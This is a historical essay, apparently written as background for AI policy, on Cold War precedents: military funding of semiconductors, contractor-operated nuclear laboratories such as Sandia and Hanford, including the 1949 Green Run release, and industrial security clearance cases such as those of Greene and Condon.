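Patrick Haggerty, who led Texas Instruments into semiconductors, knew the military market because he had headed electronics production at the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics. But research contracts can't fully explain the success of companies like his. In 1959 new semiconductor firms, including Texas Instruments, made 63 per cent of sales in the field but received only 22 per cent of its federal research and development contracts, most of which went to established electronics companies. The armed services still helped the new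 firms by buying from them, often before they had any record as military suppliers.

### The paths that failed

The military services chose and spent heavily on several designs that failed. If military money could set the direction of a technology, its effects should be easiest to see in designs the services backed this way.

Between 1950 and 1953 the Navy and the National Bureau of Standards spent about $5 million on Project Tinkertoy, which aimed to shrink electronic circuits and have machines assemble them. Slomovic judges that the project succeeded technically, but that new ways of producing transistors had made it obsolete by the time it finished.

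The Signal Corps tried again with the micro-module. Engineers put components on thin ceramic wafers of a standard size and stacked the wafers into a block, which technicians could plug into a larger circuit. The Army spent $26 million on this between 1957 and 1963, mostly at RCA. The Navy and an Army fuze laboratory worked on circuits made from thin films. The Air Force preferred "molecular electronics", in which a single piece of solid material would do the work of a whole circuit, with no parts corresponding to the circuit's individual components.

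The integrated circuit, which replaced all of these, did not come from any of the programmes. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated a circuit made entirely of semiconductor material on 28 August 1958. Sources disagree about who paid for it. Slomovic says that Kilby worked without government funding, while Mowery says that the military supported little of his research. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* says that the Army was paying for the job Kilby had been given that summer, working on modules of stacked wafers. These accounts are consistent if the Army's project brought Kilby to the problem and the company paid for his alternative. Kilby thought the module was a dead end, so the Army's choice of design influenced him mainly by prompting him to look for another approach.

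Texas Instruments had a good commercial reason to spend its own money, because it knew the armed services would buy large numbers of any small, reliable circuit. Mowery compares the prospect of these orders to a prize, because the military didn't have to pick the winning design in advance. Kilby had already shown that a circuit worked when the Air Force gave the company a $1.15 million contract to design circuits.

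Government customers also supported rivals to the transistor, such as the magnetic amplifier, in which a small current controls a larger one through a magnetic core. Sperry Rand proposed to use magnetic amplifiers in LARC, a very fast computer for the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, and expected to deliver it in February 1958 for $2.85 million. But the company's engineers had to redesign LARC with transistors, and it arrived in 1960 at a cost of $19 million. IBM, which had lost that contract, proposed a transistor computer to the Los Alamos laboratory, partly so that its engineers could learn the technology.

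Some military choices worked out well. At the Army's Diamond Ordnance Fuze Laboratories, a team that included Jay Lathrop and James Nall developed a way to make transistors by photolithography, using light to print patterns on the semiconductor. These government employees also taught the method to industry themselves. The laboratory's *Symposium on Microminiaturization of Electronic Assemblies* (1958) reports that so many military and industrial engineers asked about the work that the laboratory held a two-day meeting in Washington. Photolithography later became the standard way to make chips.

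### Faster, or in a different direction?

Much of the evidence for Misa's argument shows that the Signal Corps sped up the transistor's development. Pilot lines, new plants and large orders lowered the cost of devices that companies already wanted to make. Tilton estimated that production costs fell by 20 to 30 per cent each time the total number of devices the industry had ever made doubled. After a tenfold increase in that total, or about 3.3 doublings, a device that originally cost $20 to make would cost about $6 to $9.50.

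The shipment figures give a rough estimate of how much time government purchases saved. From 1955 to 1960 the industry shipped $1,429 million of semiconductors, of which private customers bought $809 million. The industry's cumulative shipments had passed $809 million by the autumn of 1959. By this simple estimate, private demand alone would have left manufacturers a little over a year behind by the end of 1960, with costs perhaps 20 to 35 per cent higher.

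The true delay was probably longer than the estimate. Higher costs would have discouraged private buyers, and the estimate leaves out the years before 1955, when the military bought most of the output and paid for the first production lines. It also assumes that companies would have built the same factories without a guaranteed customer. The delay could still have been shorter, because military devices were expensive and made up a smaller share of units produced than of their value.

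Military funding would have changed the transistor's direction only if the military wanted something that civilian customers didn't and manufacturers followed the military. Small size and low power don't meet this test, because hearing-aid makers wanted them too. The junction transistor doesn't meet it either, because its advantage was that it was easier to make. Silicon is the best candidate for such a change.

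Most early transistors were made of germanium, which was easier to purify than silicon and worked better at high frequencies. But heat frees electrons more readily in germanium, so a germanium transistor leaks more current as it warms up and eventually stops working properly. This sensitivity to heat mattered much more in missiles than in hearing aids, and Slomovic describes the military's demand for a wider temperature range as a major source of the market for silicon. Texas Instruments began producing silicon transistors in 1954 and had no competitor for three years. The armed services quickly adopted them for radar and missiles, but production of silicon devices did not overtake that of germanium devices until 1966.

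Those twelve years are the strongest evidence that military demand changed what companies made. Many customers kept buying germanium, while the armed services paid extra for silicon, which gave manufacturers a reason to learn how to purify and process it. That knowledge became more valuable with the integrated circuit, because silicon forms a stable oxide layer that protects and insulates the circuit's parts. The military hadn't chosen silicon for its oxide, but companies already knew how to work with silicon when they needed it for integrated circuits.

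Silicon might have replaced germanium even without the missiles. Bell Labs made a silicon transistor in January 1954, a few months before Texas Instruments announced its own, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Lost History of the Transistor*. Silicon was also useful in telephone exchanges, because a germanium switch lets some current through even when it is off. But we can't tell from Bell's work what would have happened without military money, because by then the services were paying for about half of its transistor research. Most likely the telephone system would eventually have led companies to silicon, and military orders brought the change forward by several years.

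Integrated circuits followed a similar pattern. IBM, which in 1960 was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided against using them in its new System/360 computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for the prototype Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for Minuteman II. The government bought all $4 million worth of integrated circuits sold that year. By 1965 sales had reached $79 million and the government's share had fallen to 55 per cent. Private buyers came quickly once prices fell, so cost and risk, rather than the design, had probably put them off.

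The military's influence shrank along with its share of the market. By 1978 the government bought only 10 per cent of American integrated circuits, and companies had little reason to design for it. In 1980 the Defense Department started a programme to develop very fast chips for its own equipment. Slomovic reported in 1988, while the programme was still under way, that the first phase had met its technical goals. Mowery later concluded that the programme as a whole failed to meet its objectives. It took ten years instead of six and cost nearly $900 million, more than four times the original budget.

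## Companies that ran the government's secret nuclear laboratories

In the transistor programme, the armed services paid for research in laboratories that companies owned, whereas in the nuclear weapons programme the government owned the laboratories and factories and companies ran them. Officials call such a site government-owned, contractor-operated, and it is a precedent for proposals for a government-run AI project. From 1949 AT&T did both kinds of work, developing transistors for the services in New Jersey and running Sandia, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico.

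The Atomic Energy Commission inherited the arrangement when it took over the Manhattan Project's plants in January 1947. It told Congress that it had kept the contractors because they were running the plants well and replacing them with government employees might have interrupted production (Atomic Energy Commission, 1951). The Commission considered running several later projects itself, but each time it decided that an experienced company would be quicker. Under similar contracts, the University of California ran Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, and the University of Chicago ran the Argonne laboratory.

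### Who owned, paid and decided

By law the government owned every plant that made fissionable material and everything those plants produced. The company running a plant hired the staff and managed the work, largely under its own personnel and purchasing rules. For accounting purposes, the Commission treated its largest contractors as branch offices. The Commission put money into a special bank account, and the company paid the bills from that account and kept a separate set of books, which the Commission's auditors inspected. Under the wartime system, which the Commission began to replace in 1948, three groups had checked some contractors' vouchers item by item.

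The Commission did not allow fees set as a percentage of costs, which would have rewarded a contractor for spending more. Some companies earned a fixed fee on top of their expenses, while universities running laboratories generally got no fee.

The government also carried most of the risk of an accident. According to *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988), a history of the Sandia contract, Western Electric's counsel objected that a promise limited to the money Congress had already voted might fall far short after a nuclear disaster. The Comptroller General, the government's chief auditor, agreed that the Commission could cover injuries and damage even when the contractor's own negligence had caused them, and that the bill could exceed the contract's $10 million limit. The Commission could refuse to pay only in cases of wilful misconduct or bad faith by the corporation's controlling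 officers.

The government also controlled inventions. At Sandia, employees signed patent agreements, and the Commission decided whether anyone could apply for a patent and who would own it. The Commission could also demand any drawing, letter or account book the work produced.

The company had even less say over publication. Much of the work at these sites produced Restricted Data, which only the Commission could declassify, though the Commission encouraged scientists on its basic research contracts to publish anything that contained no secrets. Even the Commission's own historians, Hewlett and Duncan (1972), who had full access to the files for *Atomic Shield*, had to invent the name "New Super" for a 1951 hydrogen bomb design because the real name was still classified.

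The Commission carried over a clause from wartime production contracts that made all of a company's work subject to a government official's approval. The official could direct the plant in detail or leave the managers alone. The Commission preferred to leave them alone where it could, since it was paying for their judgement, but the company had no right to demand that independence.

### Sandia and the president's letter

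Sandia began in 1945 as the division of Los Alamos that assembled bombs. The first commissioners had assumed there was a stockpile of bombs ready for use, and were shocked to find none when they inspected the weapons sites. They wanted to turn a laboratory device into a weapon that soldiers could handle, and David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, thought that would take factory management. The University of California's regents were happy to hand over Sandia because they thought a university shouldn't make weapons in peacetime.

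The Commission and the military asked Mervin Kelly of Bell Labs to study Sandia, and he supported having an industrial company manage it. Sandia Lab News (1974), the laboratory's newspaper, reported that the Commission's General Advisory Committee much preferred the Bell System to the other candidates. Oliver Buckley, the president of Bell Labs, sat on that committee.

Lilienthal then asked President Truman to write to the company and enclosed some drafts. On 13 May 1949, Truman sent one of them to Leroy Wilson, the president of AT&T, and a similar letter to Buckley. Truman (1949) told Wilson that he had "an opportunity to render an exceptional service in the national interest". The phrase inspired Sandia's motto, according to Sandia Lab News (2019). Truman's advisers at the Commission had probably written the phrase.

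Wilson worried about the antitrust suit, which threatened to separate Western Electric from AT&T just when the Commission wanted AT&T because its factories and laboratories worked so closely together. On 6 June two senior Justice Department officials told the Commission's lawyers that the suit was no reason not to go ahead. Wilson still wanted it on record that the government had approached AT&T, and he wanted Truman to know of his concern in case a reporter asked. Lilienthal saw the president and reported back. According to Wilson's memorandum, Lilienthal also hinted that the Justice Department had no plan to press the suit.

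Furman argues that AT&T was not simply trying to win favour, and points out that the suit went ahead. Sandia published his history while AT&T still ran the laboratory, which is a reason for some caution about his argument. Still, AT&T had little need to seek the job, since Wilson complained that it already had a great deal of defence work. Wilson's precautions suggest that he expected people to suspect a bargain. They would have had some grounds, since Kelly wrote the study and Buckley was on the committee.

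Wilson also worried about profit, and insisted that AT&T would run Sandia with no profit and no fee. After the First World War, critics had called arms manufacturers "merchants of death", and DuPont had suffered badly from it. (Furman dates the charges against DuPont to the 1920s, but the Senate hearings on the subject began in 1934.)

AT&T had never wanted a fee for running Sandia, so giving it up was less of a concession than it sounds. General James McCormack, who directed the Commission's weapons work, wanted AT&T to take a fee so that the Commission could "make AT&T pay for blunders". Frederick Lack of Western Electric refused. In return for giving up the fee, he wanted a short contract that set "good industrial practice" as the standard for judging Sandia and did not spell out every permitted cost. He got most of what he wanted, which gave AT&T more freedom in running Sandia.

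Truman's letter had asked for Bell Labs, but Western Electric signed the contract and set up a subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, with $1,000 of capital. Sandia Corporation took over the laboratory on 1 November 1949. The government owned the buildings, the furniture and the bank account. The corporation put its $1,000 into savings bonds, and in 1979 its staff showed a visiting US marshal a $1,000 bond that they said was everything it owned.

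AT&T kept the contract for nearly 44 years. In October 1993 Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, replaced it.

### DuPont leaves Hanford

DuPont built the Hanford plant in Washington State during the war to make plutonium. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who still headed the Manhattan Project, extended his other main operating contracts to the middle of 1947, but DuPont was determined to leave. According to the Department of Energy's *Postscript* to its history of the project, Groves offered General Electric a second government-owned laboratory as part of the contract to take DuPont's place. The company could work on atomic power at the laboratory, which was at Knolls, five miles from its home plant in Schenectady, New York.

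General Electric took over the Hanford plutonium plant in September 1946. It also ran the town of Richland, where 22,000 people lived in government houses and rode government buses. Physics Today's *Plutonium Production* (1951) reported a five-year extension of the contract, to June 1956. The company stayed until the mid-1960s.

Many of the staff stayed when the contractor changed. Jack Healy, a chemical engineer, went to Hanford for DuPont in 1944 to work on radiation protection, and stayed on to work for General Electric when it took over the contract. DuPont soon returned to plutonium work. In November 1950 the Commission announced that DuPont would design, build and operate a new plant on the Savannah River in South Carolina.

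### Three plants at Oak Ridge

The town of Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had three nuclear sites. Each began under a different operator, but by 1948 Union Carbide ran all three.

| Site | Main work | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| K-25 | Separating uranium-235 by gaseous diffusion | Union Carbide, from the war until 1984 |
| Y-12 | Separating uranium-235 with magnets, and later making weapon parts | Tennessee Eastman, 1943–1947; Union Carbide, 1947–1984 |
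| X-10, later Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Reactors, radioisotopes and basic research | University of Chicago, 1943–1945; Monsanto, 1945–1948; Union Carbide, 1948–1984 |

When Tennessee Eastman asked the government to relieve it of running Y-12, Union Carbide, which already ran K-25 nearby, took over. Finding a contractor for the research laboratory was harder. The Commission had hoped the University of Chicago would return to replace Monsanto, a chemical company, but the university failed to put together a management team, according to the chapter *High-Flux Years* in Johnson and Schaffer's official history (1992).

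On 31 December 1947, two senior Commission officials went to Oak Ridge to tell the staff that Union Carbide would take over on 1 March, according to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex. One was James Fisk of Bell Labs, then the Commission's director of research.

It is less clear when Monsanto left. Most likely the company gave notice in the spring of 1947 and stayed on as caretaker until Union Carbide arrived. Groves had extended its contract to the middle of 1947, and Hewlett and Duncan place its withdrawal among the events of early 1947. Another history from the Y-12 National Security Complex is probably wrong to say that the contract lapsed in December 1946 and that no contractor ran the laboratory for the next fourteen months.

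Other contractors ran the town, with one managing the houses and services and another operating the buses. Union Carbide gained more nuclear work from its position at Oak Ridge. In December 1950 the Commission chose it to run a new diffusion plant at Paducah, Kentucky. Union Carbide announced in 1982 that it was leaving Oak Ridge, and Martin Marietta took over in 1984.

### What crossed the wall

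Very few people moved between Sandia and the Bell System. On the day AT&T took over, only 14 of Sandia's 1,742 employees had come from Bell companies. The number rose to about 70 by April 1953, but in 1987 it was 13 in a workforce of 8,200. They had influence beyond their numbers because many were senior managers. By 1988, seven of Sandia's presidents had come from Bell Labs and two from Western Electric. The contract also let Sandia borrow a purchasing expert or an accountant from anywhere in the Bell System for as long as it needed one.

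An engineer returning to Bell Labs from Albuquerque could use what he had learned about managing a project or testing a component, but he could not take the drawings, and he still had to protect Restricted Data. He could not tell colleagues without clearances why one design had worked and another had failed if the answer would reveal something about a weapon.

The companies and the government shared patents more easily. Western Electric let the government use its patents in Sandia's atomic weapons for free, and the government licensed to AT&T the government-owned patents from Sandia's work. AT&T was wary of appearing to profit from the arrangement, and until October 1983 it sold Sandia only communications equipment. Commission contractors elsewhere could often supply their own products to the sites they ran, as long as they charged no more than other customers paid.

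The Commission knew that the contracts gave some companies an advantage, and wrote in its 1951 report that contractors were acquiring technical knowledge that secrecy made "obtainable in no other way". It tried to reduce the advantage by hiring more companies and declassifying what it could, such as a handbook on cooling reactors with liquid metal. But an outside company could not catch up on reactors by reading journals, the way RCA and Raytheon had with the transistor, so secrecy protected the contractors' lead over their commercial rivals as well as the country's lead over the Soviet Union.

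General Electric had the most to gain. It and Westinghouse, which had developed a submarine reactor for the Commission, later became the two leading American builders of nuclear power stations. At Hanford, General Electric had spent years running reactors and training staff at public expense, which few rivals had done. The work did not give the company a product it could sell, because Hanford's plutonium reactors were built around graphite blocks, while its commercial design boiled water.

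Furman says that AT&T had little to gain from running Sandia except the government's goodwill, which became valuable when the Defense Department supported the company in the antitrust case that ended in the 1956 decree.

### The release of radioactive iodine in December 1949

Hanford's reactors turned some of their uranium fuel into plutonium. To extract it, workers dissolved the fuel in acid, which released radioactive gases. The most dangerous for people nearby was iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland. Its radioactivity falls by half every eight days. By 1949 Hanford commonly let fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it, and scrubbers in the plant removed about 90 per cent of the remaining iodine from the gas.

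The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Air Force wanted to know how much plutonium the Soviets were making, which gases from their plants might indicate. In March, an aircraft had tried to follow the gases from Hanford, but its instruments lost them within two miles because the plant was releasing so little. ACHRE, the presidential Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, found that officials from the Air Force, the Commission and General Electric met at Hanford on 25 October and agreed to release enough radioactive gas for the instruments to follow.

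On the night of 2 December, workers dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, with the scrubbers off. Fuel that fresh contains roughly 600 times as much iodine-131 as fuel cooled for 90 days, and about ten times as much of the iodine escapes without scrubbers. Staff called the fuel "green", and the experiment became known as the Green Run.

GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, puts the recorded release from the Green Run at about 7,800 curies of iodine-131, roughly twice what the planners had predicted. (One curie is 37 billion radioactive decays a second.) A scientist who recalculated the figure in 1992 got about 11,000. The release was almost certainly Hanford's largest in a single day. But the plant had let out nearly 685,000 curies between 1944 and 1947, in the rush to make plutonium, so the Green Run added about one per cent to that total.

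The plan called for weather that would carry the gas away well above the ground, but the gas stayed in the area for several days. Staff found iodine on plants at up to 400 times the level they considered safe for livestock over the long term, and in animals' thyroids at up to 80 times the limit. Nobody had warned the people who lived there, and GAO found no sign that anyone estimated their doses at the time.

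Healy, who planned the release for General Electric, said in the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Studies* (1995) that the decision had been "made at the top". He suspected that the Commission, the company and the Pentagon had all approved it. He told ACHRE that he had given the final go-ahead himself, despite the weather, and remembered no pressure from the Air Force. Another contractor official told GAO that the Commission had not wanted to proceed and that the Air Force had overruled it. General Electric's staff normally decided when to process fuel, which fits Healy's version. Responsibility was hard to establish because three organisations were involved and the records were secret.

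The public learned of the release in 1986, more than 36 years later. Officials declassified most of the technical report in 1989. The physicist Mark Goodman, who studied these experiments, notes that the government did not admit the intelligence purpose until 1993. (Goodman gives the release as roughly 8,000 curies, which is the usual rounded figure.)

A warning in 1949 would have let people leave or stay indoors. It would not have stopped children from drinking the milk, which was the main danger, because scientists had not yet realised that cows grazing on contaminated grass pass iodine-131 into their milk. ACHRE concluded that the effects on public health had been quite limited. The National Park Service states that the experiment caused long-term illness in many local people, which goes further than the evidence. In 2002, a large federally funded study of people exposed as children to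 Hanford's iodine finished without finding more thyroid disease among those with higher estimated doses.

The damage to trust is easier to establish. In 1994 Tom Bailie, who farmed near Hanford, showed ACHRE a map of what he called a "death mile", where he said every family had thyroid problems, handicapped children or cancer. The committee doubted that any federal study, however good, would convince people like him. If his fears were unfounded, the government's secrecy had destroyed its best means of reassuring him.

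ACHRE accepted that the purpose of the Green Run had to be secret, since the Soviets might otherwise have learned to hide their plants. But the risk did not have to be secret too, since the government often announced atomic bomb tests in advance without explaining how the bombs worked. Hanford's managers had a harder problem, because figures for its pollution could help an enemy work out how much plutonium it made. That was one reason they published no figures on contaminated fish in the Columbia River for many years after 1954. They also worried about public relations, and once everything was classified, outsiders could not tell which reason had mattered more.

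It is not clear that the Green Run was worth it. An aircraft detected the gas more than 100 miles away, but contaminated instruments spoiled many measurements. When the Commission described methods of finding foreign plutonium plants in 1952, it relied on Hanford's routine surveys and mentioned the experiment only in a list of times when staff had used a particular instrument.

### Did company management help?

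Defenders of the contractor system say it brought in people the government could not have hired. The Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* lists recruiting scientific talent among the system's original purposes. Sandia National Laboratories' *GOCO Heritage* quotes an advisory board to the Secretary of Energy, which in July 1992 called company management "a major factor" in keeping good scientists at the laboratories.

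Both are official sources praising their own arrangements, and neither compares these laboratories with similar ones that the government ran. Government employees could do excellent work, as those at the Army's fuze laboratory had with photolithography. The argument is more convincing for Sandia and Hanford, which immediately needed people who could run a factory. AT&T and General Electric had thousands of them, and the Commission had very few.

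The other claim is that a company could stand up to officials better than a civil servant could. Sandia's contract let AT&T use its own methods, and because AT&T received no fee, it had less to lose by giving unwelcome advice. Companies could also leave, as DuPont, Monsanto and Tennessee Eastman all did within a few years of the war, and the government then had to look for replacements.

Herbert Parker, who led radiation protection at Hanford, showed some of this independence after the Green Run. In his report for December 1949 he judged that the risk had been "negligible", but wrote that his staff would resist any attempt to repeat the experiment. The residents could not read that report. Security rules also sometimes prevented a company's engineers from taking sensible precautions. During the war DuPont proposed a practice evacuation at Hanford in case of an accident, and Groves refused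 because it would have revealed too much about the project.

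## Security clearances and loyalty screening of company scientists

An engineer at a defence contractor needed a security clearance to read a drawing classified Secret, and staff at AI companies need one today to work on classified projects. The officials who granted clearances did not employ the engineer and could not dismiss anyone, but losing a clearance could still end a career in private industry. The engineer might never find out who had made the accusation against them.

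### Applying for a clearance

Before the Second World War, the government only occasionally checked workers in private arms plants. In March 1946 the War Department began requiring contractors to sign secrecy agreements that barred them from showing an employee Secret or Top Secret information without written consent. The Navy adopted the same standard in 1947. *A Study of the Federal Industrial Personnel Security Programs* (Young, 1965) reports that each service at first issued its own clearances and did not always accept the others', so a company could need three separate approvals for one site.

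The company applied for the clearance, and military investigators checked the employee. The detailed rules that Young describes date from the early 1960s, but practice in 1950 was probably broadly similar. For a Secret clearance, investigators looked up American citizens in the files of several government agencies. For Top Secret, they also examined the person's reputation, integrity and loyalty over the previous fifteen years or since the age of eighteen, whichever was shorter. Companies could approve their own staff for Confidential material unless the application form revealed a problem, such as membership of a group on the Attorney General's list of subversive organisations.

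Investigators talked to friends and colleagues about a person's politics, reading and marriage. In November 1949 the Defense Department adopted six criteria for derogatory information, which covered people's associations as well as their actions. Officials were to refuse a clearance if they had "reasonable grounds" to believe one of the criteria applied.

The services sent doubtful cases to a Personnel Security Board with one member each from the Army, Navy and Air Force. If the board refused a clearance, the employee had thirty days to request a hearing before a second board. The employee received a letter of general charges and could bring a lawyer and witnesses, but could not read the investigators' reports, learn who the informants were or question them. Board members usually had not met the informants either and relied on an investigator's summary.

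In 1953 regional boards in New York, Chicago and San Francisco replaced both boards and applied a stricter test, under which they could approve a clearance only if it was "clearly consistent with the interests of national security". An unresolved doubt was now enough to deny a clearance, where officials had previously needed reasonable grounds for suspicion.

### William Greene and the Navy's letter

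William Greene joined the Engineering and Research Corporation (ERCO), a Maryland company that made equipment for the armed services, as a junior engineer in 1937. He rose to vice president and general manager, earning $18,000 a year, and designed a rocket launcher that the Navy used for years. By early 1950 the armed services had given him security clearance three times, twice for Top Secret.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Personnel Security Board warned ERCO in November 1951 that the company's own clearances were in danger because of Greene. A company needed a clearance for its premises as well as its staff, and under the rules Young describes, it could not get the premises clearance unless its key managers were cleared. ERCO therefore risked losing all its classified work if it kept Greene in his post. Its president replied that Greene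 was loyal and that the firm needed him, but Greene went on leave, and the board revoked his clearances in December.

The board alleged that between 1943 and 1947 Greene had associated with Communists, visited Soviet embassy officials and attended a dinner given by a suspect organisation. At his hearing in January 1952, he said that the Communists were friends of his former wife, whose politics had helped end the marriage, and that he had gone to the embassy to sell ERCO's products. ERCO executives and military officers supported him. The government called no witnesses, and six days later the appeal board restored his access to Secret work.

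In April 1953, after the Secretary of Defense had abolished that board but before its replacement existed, Navy Secretary Robert Anderson told ERCO to keep Greene away from all classified Navy work. Anderson held no hearing. ERCO had agreed to follow a security manual that required it to exclude anyone the secretary named, though the manual added that this "does not imply the dismissal" of the employee. The distinction did not help Greene, who was ERCO's general manager. The company's chairman, Henry Berliner, later swore that there was no work Greene could do without a clearance and that ERCO had no other reason to let him go.

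A company with a large civilian business, such as AT&T, could have moved an engineer to unclassified work. ERCO had little such work, and neither did the rest of the aircraft industry, which depended on defence contracts. The best job Greene could find was as a draftsman for an architectural firm, at $4,400 a year.

Greene had a second hearing in April 1954. By then the charges included belonging to a left-wing bookshop association, having *Das Kapital* at home, and investing about $1,000 in a radio station whose news supposedly followed the Communist line. He said he invested because he liked classical music, and the station later became known as Washington's "Good Music Station". Several Supreme Court justices had attended the suspect dinner. Board members asked his witnesses whether his former wife had received dinner guests in overalls, and whether the beds in the house had mattresses.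 They also read statements by unnamed friends, one of whom did not think Greene was a Communist but believed his wife had influenced him.

The board ruled against Greene, and in March 1956 a review board in Washington upheld the decision. Officials also added a new charge, that he was an unreliable witness.

### Edward Condon at Corning

Edward Condon helped explain radioactive decay with quantum theory, directed research at Westinghouse, and after the war headed the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. In March 1948 the House Committee on Un-American Activities called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* (Wang, 2001) traces the attack to his campaign for civilian control of atomic energy and his support for scientific exchange with the Soviet Union. The committee quoted an FBI letter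 that linked him to an alleged spy, but left out the letter's next sentence, that there was no evidence the contact was related to espionage. The Atomic Energy Commission cleared him later that year.

Corning Glass Works hired Condon as research director in 1951. The company was casting huge pieces of optical glass, some of them 52 inches across, for the Air Force to use in aerial photography and wind tunnels. *The Generations of Corning* (Dyer and Gross, 2001), a history of the company, recounts that Navy security officers demanded a new clearance soon after Condon arrived. When the Navy would not grant one, Corning put a colleague in charge of the business side of its classified work in April 1952 and kept Condon as director. Condon spent much of his effort on fundamental research, which he thought the company neglected.

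The regional board questioned Condon for two days in April 1954 and cleared him that summer. Two days after the clearance became public in October, Navy Secretary Charles Thomas suspended it and asked the board to investigate again. Vice President Richard Nixon, who was campaigning in the congressional elections, claimed credit for the suspension. Condon pointed out that four boards had already cleared him, and said he would be pleased to be cleared a fifth time. But Thomas told William Decker, Corning's president, that the company would get no classified business while Condon was research director. Condon resigned just before Christmas, saying he would not go through an endless series of reviews.

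Thomas's threat probably did more to end Condon's job than the suspension, because Corning had already managed for more than two years with a research director who had no clearance. The threat may not have been the only reason, since in September Decker had worried that Condon did not seem to recognise a laboratory project he had discussed a few days earlier.

Condon's trouble with the Navy continued after he left industry. New York University withdrew an offer amid rumours that hiring him would cost it federal money, and Wang reports that Thomas Gates, a Navy official and a trustee of the University of Pennsylvania, kept him from a permanent post there. In 1956 he became chairman of physics at Washington University in St. Louis, where the chancellor, the physicist Arthur Compton, had hired others in similar situations.

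### Fort Monmouth, 1953

The Signal Corps laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, supervised the military's transistor contract with Bell Labs. Their staff worked for the government and came under a separate loyalty programme, but the case for screening electronics engineers was strongest here because the laboratories had employed spies. Monmouth Timeline's *1945 Marks the End of the Soviet Spy Ring at Fort Monmouth* places a Soviet ring there and among the Signal Corps' contractors from 1942 to 1945. Two of its members, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, went on to work for Western Electric, and the ring had scattered by 1946. Zahl's *Physics in the Signal Corps* (1952) puts the civilian staff at about 50 in 1930 and 14,800 in 1943. Hiring that fast can't have left much time for background checks.

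From 1946, Andrew Reid, the head of security, investigated scores of employees. Local loyalty boards cleared most of them, and the Army reinstated those it had dismissed. General Kirke Lawton, who took command in 1951, thought the boards were too lenient. According to Moment's *The Other Rosenbergs* (2011), he secretly alerted Senator Joseph McCarthy's investigating subcommittee in 1953, against his superiors' wishes.

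The Army had already suspended several employees when McCarthy cut short his honeymoon in October 1953 to hold closed hearings in New York, according to Time's *Toward a McCarthaginian Peace*. He suspected that members of Julius Rosenberg's spy ring were still active after Rosenberg's execution that June. The subcommittee also questioned people from contractors, including ITT's Federal Telecommunication Laboratories. InfoAge, the museum on the site, records that McCarthy visited on 20 October and that the Army, with President Eisenhower's approval, refused to give him the personnel files.

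Monmouth Timeline's *Tail Gunner Joe Sets His Sights on Fort Monmouth* lists some grounds for suspension, such as attending a benefit rally for Russian children or belonging to a suspect union branch. The Army suspended and reinstated Allan Weisner, a 29-year-old physicist, three times because of doubts about his father's loyalty, according to his lawyer, cited in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Jewish Physicist Reinstated by Army After Security Investigation*. Most of those suspended were Jewish, and the Anti-Defamation League asked the Army to find out whether antisemitism had played a part. David Oshinsky, McCarthy's biographer, told Moment that the civilian security force was "very anti-Semitic".

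Sources count the Monmouth suspensions differently. In April 1954 John Phelps, a Yale instructor who had studied the cases, counted 21 people suspended and 24 who had lost their clearances but kept their jobs. He called the second group "a so-called leper colony" in a talk reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Yale Man Claims Monmouth Case Handled Unfairly*. Monmouth Timeline gives a final total of 42 suspended, of whom 40 eventually returned and two resigned. The totals probably differ because the Army kept suspending and reinstating people for some time. The investigation exposed no spies. The Senate censured McCarthy in December 1954, and in its summary of his hearings it now acknowledges his exaggerated claims and disregard of due process.

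### How many people had to pass a test?

The industrial programme covered perhaps three million employees of defence contractors in the mid-1950s. The figure is necessarily rough, partly because companies approved people for Confidential material themselves. In *The Operation of Personnel Security Programs*, the legal scholar Brown (1955) describes the industrial programme as one of five main federal programmes, alongside those for 2.4 million civil servants and for the armed forces, which had a million more people.

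In his 1958 book, *Loyalty and Security*, Brown estimated that about 13.5 million Americans, a fifth of the workforce, had to meet some loyalty test. He counted everyone whose job carried such a requirement, including both teachers who only had to sign an oath and engineers whose friends had talked to investigators. Most of the people he counted never faced a charge.

Figures on job losses are more detailed for civil servants than for contractors' staff. *The Federal Employee Loyalty-Security Program*, a law review note of 1956, reports that agencies dismissed about 3,600 people under Eisenhower's programme between May 1953 and June 1955. Another 4,315 left with damaging information in their files. Together they were about 0.35 per cent of the 2.3 million federal employees (the note misplaces the decimal point and gives 0.035 per cent). Only 342 people went through a hearing. The total probably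 exaggerates the programme's effect, since many of those counted left through ordinary channels and may not have known that anyone considered them a risk.

For contractors, a count of clearance refusals would understate how many engineers were affected by screening. It would leave out those whom a company quietly moved to other work and those it never put forward because it expected trouble getting them cleared.

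A study by the lawyer Adam Yarmolinsky gives a better idea of what an accusation involved. He published 50 cases, concerning 51 people, from several programmes, including the industrial one. Officials eventually cleared 29 of the 51. Suspensions lasted eight and a half months on average, usually without pay until the person won the case, and legal fees averaged $367. Nineteen of the 51 had been investigated at least once before. Yarmolinsky could not see the government's files and did not choose a random sample, so his cases can't show how often the boards were wrong. Time's *An Orwellian Glimpse* described some of the people in his cases as obvious security risks and others as just as obviously loyal.

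### Spies and false alarms

The law review note defended a lower standard of proof than a criminal court uses. A court lets some guilty people go free to protect the innocent, but one spy in a weapons laboratory can do enormous damage, so the government had reason to exclude people on suspicion. It also had reason to protect informants, who might stop talking if they expected to face the people they had accused.

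Screening did sometimes work. U.S. News & World Report's *Hunt for Reds in U.S. Employ* credits Eisenhower's recheck of federal employees with uncovering Joseph Petersen, who received seven years in prison for misusing communications intelligence secrets. But Petersen had been helping the Dutch, so asking about Communist friends would not have exposed him.

Screening was difficult because far more employees had left-wing friends than were spies. If 4 of a laboratory's 4,000 employees are spies, and investigators suspend all four along with 1 per cent of the loyal employees, about 40 of the 44 people suspended will be loyal. A good hearing could separate the spies from the loyal employees, but neither the boards nor the accused could question the informants. The accused were best placed to know whether a former friend was mistaken or had a grudge.

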